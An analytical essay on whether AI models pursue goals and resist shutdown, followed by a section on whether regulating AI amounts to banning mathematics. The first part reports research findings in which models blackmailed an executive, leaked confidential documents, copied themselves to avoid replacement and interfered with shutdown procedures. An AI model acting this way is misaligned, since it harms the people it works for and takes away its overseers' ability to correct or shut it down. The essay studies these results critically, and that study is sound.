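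Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Prompting a model to "really go for it" improved results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, so goal-directedness looks like a fairly stable trait that varies between models. This is evidence against the claim that AI has no goals, at least if having goals means steering towards an outcome. The results also suggest that these models were less single-minded than the coffee robot. But the results date from early 2025, and newer models may be more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues measured only how models pursue goals that people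 give them, so their results don't show whether models have goals of their own.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one small OpenAI model in a maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the maze and some of the model's upcoming moves from its network's internal activity.

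The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys are worth collecting. So the model can take an intermediate step because the goal requires it, or out of something like habit. Neither explanation involves a drive to dominate, but any test of self-preservation has to separate the two.

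### Models facing replacement

The best-known evidence that models may act against people comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace Alex that day with a system that had the opposite aims. It also learned that the executive was having an affair.

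The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. In control versions with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could step in, so blackmail was apparently the model's only way to protect its goal. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

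The comparisons between versions are more informative than the rates themselves. In one version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. A model has no reason to resist here under the coffee argument, because its successor would do the same job. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, but Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86%. In some runs the models distrusted what the executive had said about the replacement, and in others they asserted that self-preservation was critical. That assertion looks more like bad reasoning, or an imitation of the many fictional computers that refuse to be switched off, than a calculation about the goal.

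Another version removed the threat of replacement and left only the conflict over goals. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival that shared their goal, at rates from 4% to 100%. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, one at a time, some of them direct opposites. It leaked documents under every one, from 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when its goal was to protect individual autonomy. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since very different goals led to the same harmful means. The wide range of rates is also evidence for LeCun's view that a well-chosen objective makes a large difference.

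A direct instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. So stating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, though LeCun's safeguards would presumably be stronger than a line in a prompt.

The controls can't show that the models were pursuing a goal instead of playing a part, because removing the threat and the conflict also removes the reason a character in the story would have for blackmail. Anthropic tried to find out whether the models thought the situation was real by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaves only because it thinks it is in a test. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, what a model writes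 about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

### Scripts and subgoals

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argued that researchers' scripts explain most of the alarming results. The historian Yuval Noah Harari often tells how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Harari doesn't mention that the researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person, gave it a false name and helped it when it lost track of the task.

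Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. He said the chatbot really didn't want anyone to shut it down. The essay traces the story to an Apollo Research experiment whose prompt told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs and added, "Nothing else matters." Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report.

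When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is Russell's argument, and it is a weaker claim than the one Hinton had made to his audience, that the machines "want to survive like we do". The Apollo prompt counts against the stronger claim but fits the weaker one, because the researchers supplied the goal and the model treated staying in operation as a means to it.

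The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees with the modest version too. She told the magazine that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start collecting all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. That is true, but people care about many things besides coffee, including what others will think of them. Russell's robot has no other goal, and Apollo prompted a model to behave the same way. Mitchell's example therefore gives good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will seek power, but less reason to trust one with a narrow objective. Like Shanahan and his co-authors, she warned that a system that is only playing a role could still do great damage.

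The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and denies that survival can be a mere subgoal. He argues that a system cares about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which must keep repairing itself and could always fail. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist, so on his account it has no stake in them. He may well be right about caring, but the coffee robot prevents the shutdown without caring about its survival in that sense.

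### Shutdown tests

A dispute in 2025 shows that the wording of a test can affect whether a model resists shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown procedure while solving maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and proposed a more mundane explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade later found that several newer models still sometimes interfered even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

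Even if ambiguous instructions explain the original result, the models still put the task ahead of the shutdown. This behavior fits the view that they pursue goals, and it doesn't require an instinct for self-preservation. But it also supports LeCun's claim that designers can often remove the problem by saying what they want.

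## Does regulating AI mean banning math?

In March 2024, Andreessen posted, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." The year before, according to Hays, he had called AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" and put "math" in brackets after "AI". Chips, however, are manufactured goods rather than math, and governments regulate such goods all the time. Much of the dispute is about chips.

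Horowitz gives a fuller version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), recorded that February. He recalls telling a White House official that AI is math at its core, so anyone restricting models is either "outlawing parts of math" or telling people "you can't do enough math". These are different complaints, because outlawing a part of math would forbid certain calculations of any size, while limiting how much math people can do would leave every formula legal and restrict only very large computations.

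### What the official is supposed to have said

According to Horowitz, the official answered that the government could do that, had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s, and still kept some of that work classified. Andreessen told the story in July 2024, when the two men explained why they were endorsing Donald Trump, and in his version the official threatened to use that power. As Fortune reported his account, which Andreessen called "verbatim", the official said that whole areas of physics had become state secrets, that the research had "vanished", and that the government would now classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

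The only evidence for the remark is what the two investors remember. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz, on the same 2024 podcast, listing the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary among the people they had met. Neither man's account attributes the remark to any of them. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that Andreessen found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and described the staff as young and "radicalized". When the story resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied "True", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but his reply adds no detail.

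Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also met Biden officials. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes his response to a different allegation, that the administration planned to let only a few companies build AI. He said the talks were "Never anything like that".

The policies the administration adopted were mostly about hardware and reporting. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, explains in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and his colleagues saw computing power as the key to AI and spent 2021 and 2022 putting export controls on chips in place. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies tell the government about very large training runs. A later rule briefly put model weights under export control, as Lawfare notes, but Trump rescinded it after returning to office. None of these measures classified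 any mathematics, so if an official did make the threat, the administration did not carry it out.

### Nuclear secrets

People who call AI regulation a ban on math may mean that a ban is impossible because the knowledge is public, that it is illegitimate because mathematics is thought or speech, or that in practice it would cover far too much. The nuclear comparison mostly tests whether a ban is possible and whether American law allows one.

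The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about designing atomic weapons and making the material for them, no matter who discovered it. Even a bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home is restricted, or "born secret". American law has therefore restricted some calculations for eighty years, but universities still teach how fission works, and the government released a great deal of reactor science in the 1950s.

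In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, to stop it from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified material. A federal judge forbade publication anyway. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on the ban. The case weakens the claim that courts would never allow such censorship and supports the claim that censorship fails once the pieces are public.

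Horowitz thinks nuclear secrecy achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union obtained the bomb, including its exact trigger mechanism. But the Soviet Union got the design through spies, and it would have had little reason to steal it if published physics had been enough. Horowitz also wonders whether classification explains why fundamental physics has progressed so slowly since the 1940s, but he offers no evidence and admits that he doesn't know what is still secret.

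Getting enriched uranium or plutonium has always been a bigger obstacle to building a nuclear bomb than secrecy. Many countries have physicists who understand the principles, but far fewer have the materials, and inspectors concentrate on those. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, as Buchanan's policy assumed.

### Is code speech?

The encryption controls of the 1990s are a better precedent for the slogan, because the government did restrict the publication of mathematics. It treated strong encryption software as a weapon, required a licence to export it, and counted posting it online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption method he had devised. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression, and found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The court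 then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they reached a decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The government had told him he could export them in a printed book but not as electronic files. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government can regulate this function if the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

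Weights are further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's program, which he wrote and other people could read. Weights are produced by training, and hardly anybody can read them. Still, researchers learn a lot from one another's published weights, so a court might protect them to some extent.

The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The order came in the week of Fable's release and did not specify the security concern. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos again about two weeks later. The department had lifted the remaining limits by 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable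 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department can impose such controls by letter, without consulting the public. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, which Just Security thought was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that Anthropic had a plausible defence, because the rules exempt widely distributed software, partly to protect free expression. It also argues that the rules do not establish that using a model counts as exporting it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, again argued that code is speech.

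The episode counts against the idea that governments can't restrict AI. Anthropic kept the weights on its own computers, so a single letter was enough to take both models away from everyone. But the episode also gives people a reason to distrust regulators, because officials shut down a product without publicly explaining why. Techdirt accused Andreessen and Horowitz of hypocrisy for not objecting when their own candidate did this. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks did object, warning that such restrictions could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

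### What the laws require

The main state laws on advanced AI are much milder than the June order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

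Neither law forbids a formula, an algorithm or a training run of any size. A mathematician can invent a better way to train models and publish it without notifying either state government.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is far beyond anything a hobbyist could reach. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip would need 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach it. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time would take about 32,000 chips running day and night. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $140 million.

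The failure of the encryption controls is a poor guide to whether governments can regulate large AI training runs. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software, and programmers abroad could write their own. A large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it much easier for a government to find.

Andreessen warned in 2024 that AI rules would create a cartel, an "OPEC of AI". SB 53 and the RAISE Act give little support to that fear, because they put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Altman told an interviewer that safety rules for the most powerful systems should affect only OpenAI and a handful of others.

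Almost everything governments regulate can be described as math, physics or chemistry, just as Amodei said that brains are math too. Making dynamite is chemistry, and false accounting is mostly arithmetic. A slot machine calculates probabilities, and Nevada requires it to be designed to pay back at least a set share of the money bet. In each case, the law applies to what people do with the calculations or chemicals and doesn't ban the underlying math or science.

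### Where the slogan has a point

Compute thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve. If a new method cuts the computation needed for some ability by a factor of ten, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train takes 10^25 (about 3,200 chips for 90 days), and SB 53 no longer applies. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Horowitz complained that Biden officials who expected only a few companies to build large models had apparently never heard of it. California can lower its threshold, but if it keeps doing so, the law will eventually cover fairly ordinary computing.

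Published weights are also hard to recall. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have copies, a government has little hope of getting them all back, so the comparison with encryption is fair. To control such a model, the government would have to act before publication, when American courts are most suspicious of restrictions on speech.

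Both problems came up in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a way to shut down the models they controlled, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Critics feared that this would discourage companies from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because a smaller model could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and no ban on release.

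Broad definitions are a more immediate danger than either of these. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in Congress in September 2026, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

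Del Schlangen points out in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill also covers "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw existing AI, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

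That is a serious criticism. "Could lead to" has no obvious limit, and plenty of ordinary software speeds up AI research, including the free programming libraries that many labs use. Such software might escape the bill only if courts decided that it was not an AI system. Schlangen's complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do is weaker, since laws against keeping anthrax are also based on what it could do. The bill's sponsors probably meant it to cover today's most advanced models, because they want to pause the development of such models.

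Some people who favour strict regulation also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he rejects a permanent ban by one country as going too far. Horowitz's complaint about not being allowed to do "enough math" fits this bill fairly well but makes little sense applied to SB 53.

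Montana has gone in the opposite direction. Its Right to Compute Act (2025) treats the use of computers as part of people's rights to property and free expression. The state can restrict lawful computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the act counts preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes as compelling interests, and it requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The act also cannot stop Congress from passing a stricter law.

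### Regulating uses instead of models

Andreessen and Horowitz objected in particular to regulating AI as a technology instead of its applications. There is a good case for focusing on applications, because the same model can tutor a child or write a fraudulent email, and only the fraud hurts anyone. A law against fraud needs no compute threshold, so it doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve.

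Horowitz compared the Biden approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and nobody can control. But governments regulate cars as well as driving, and manufacturers have to meet safety standards before they can sell a car. Rules on uses can also affect far more businesses than rules on models. A law about AI in hiring, for example, could apply to every company that uses AI to choose staff, including the start-ups that Andreessen and Horowitz want to protect.

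A rule on uses comes too late for some harms. The threat of prosecution may not deter someone who wants to release a deadly virus, and the developer is best placed to test whether a model would help such a person before anyone else can use it. Such a rule also works best when a user has done something wrong. If an agent gets round a restriction to finish its task, as some models did in the shutdown tests, the user may have asked only for the answer to a maths problem.
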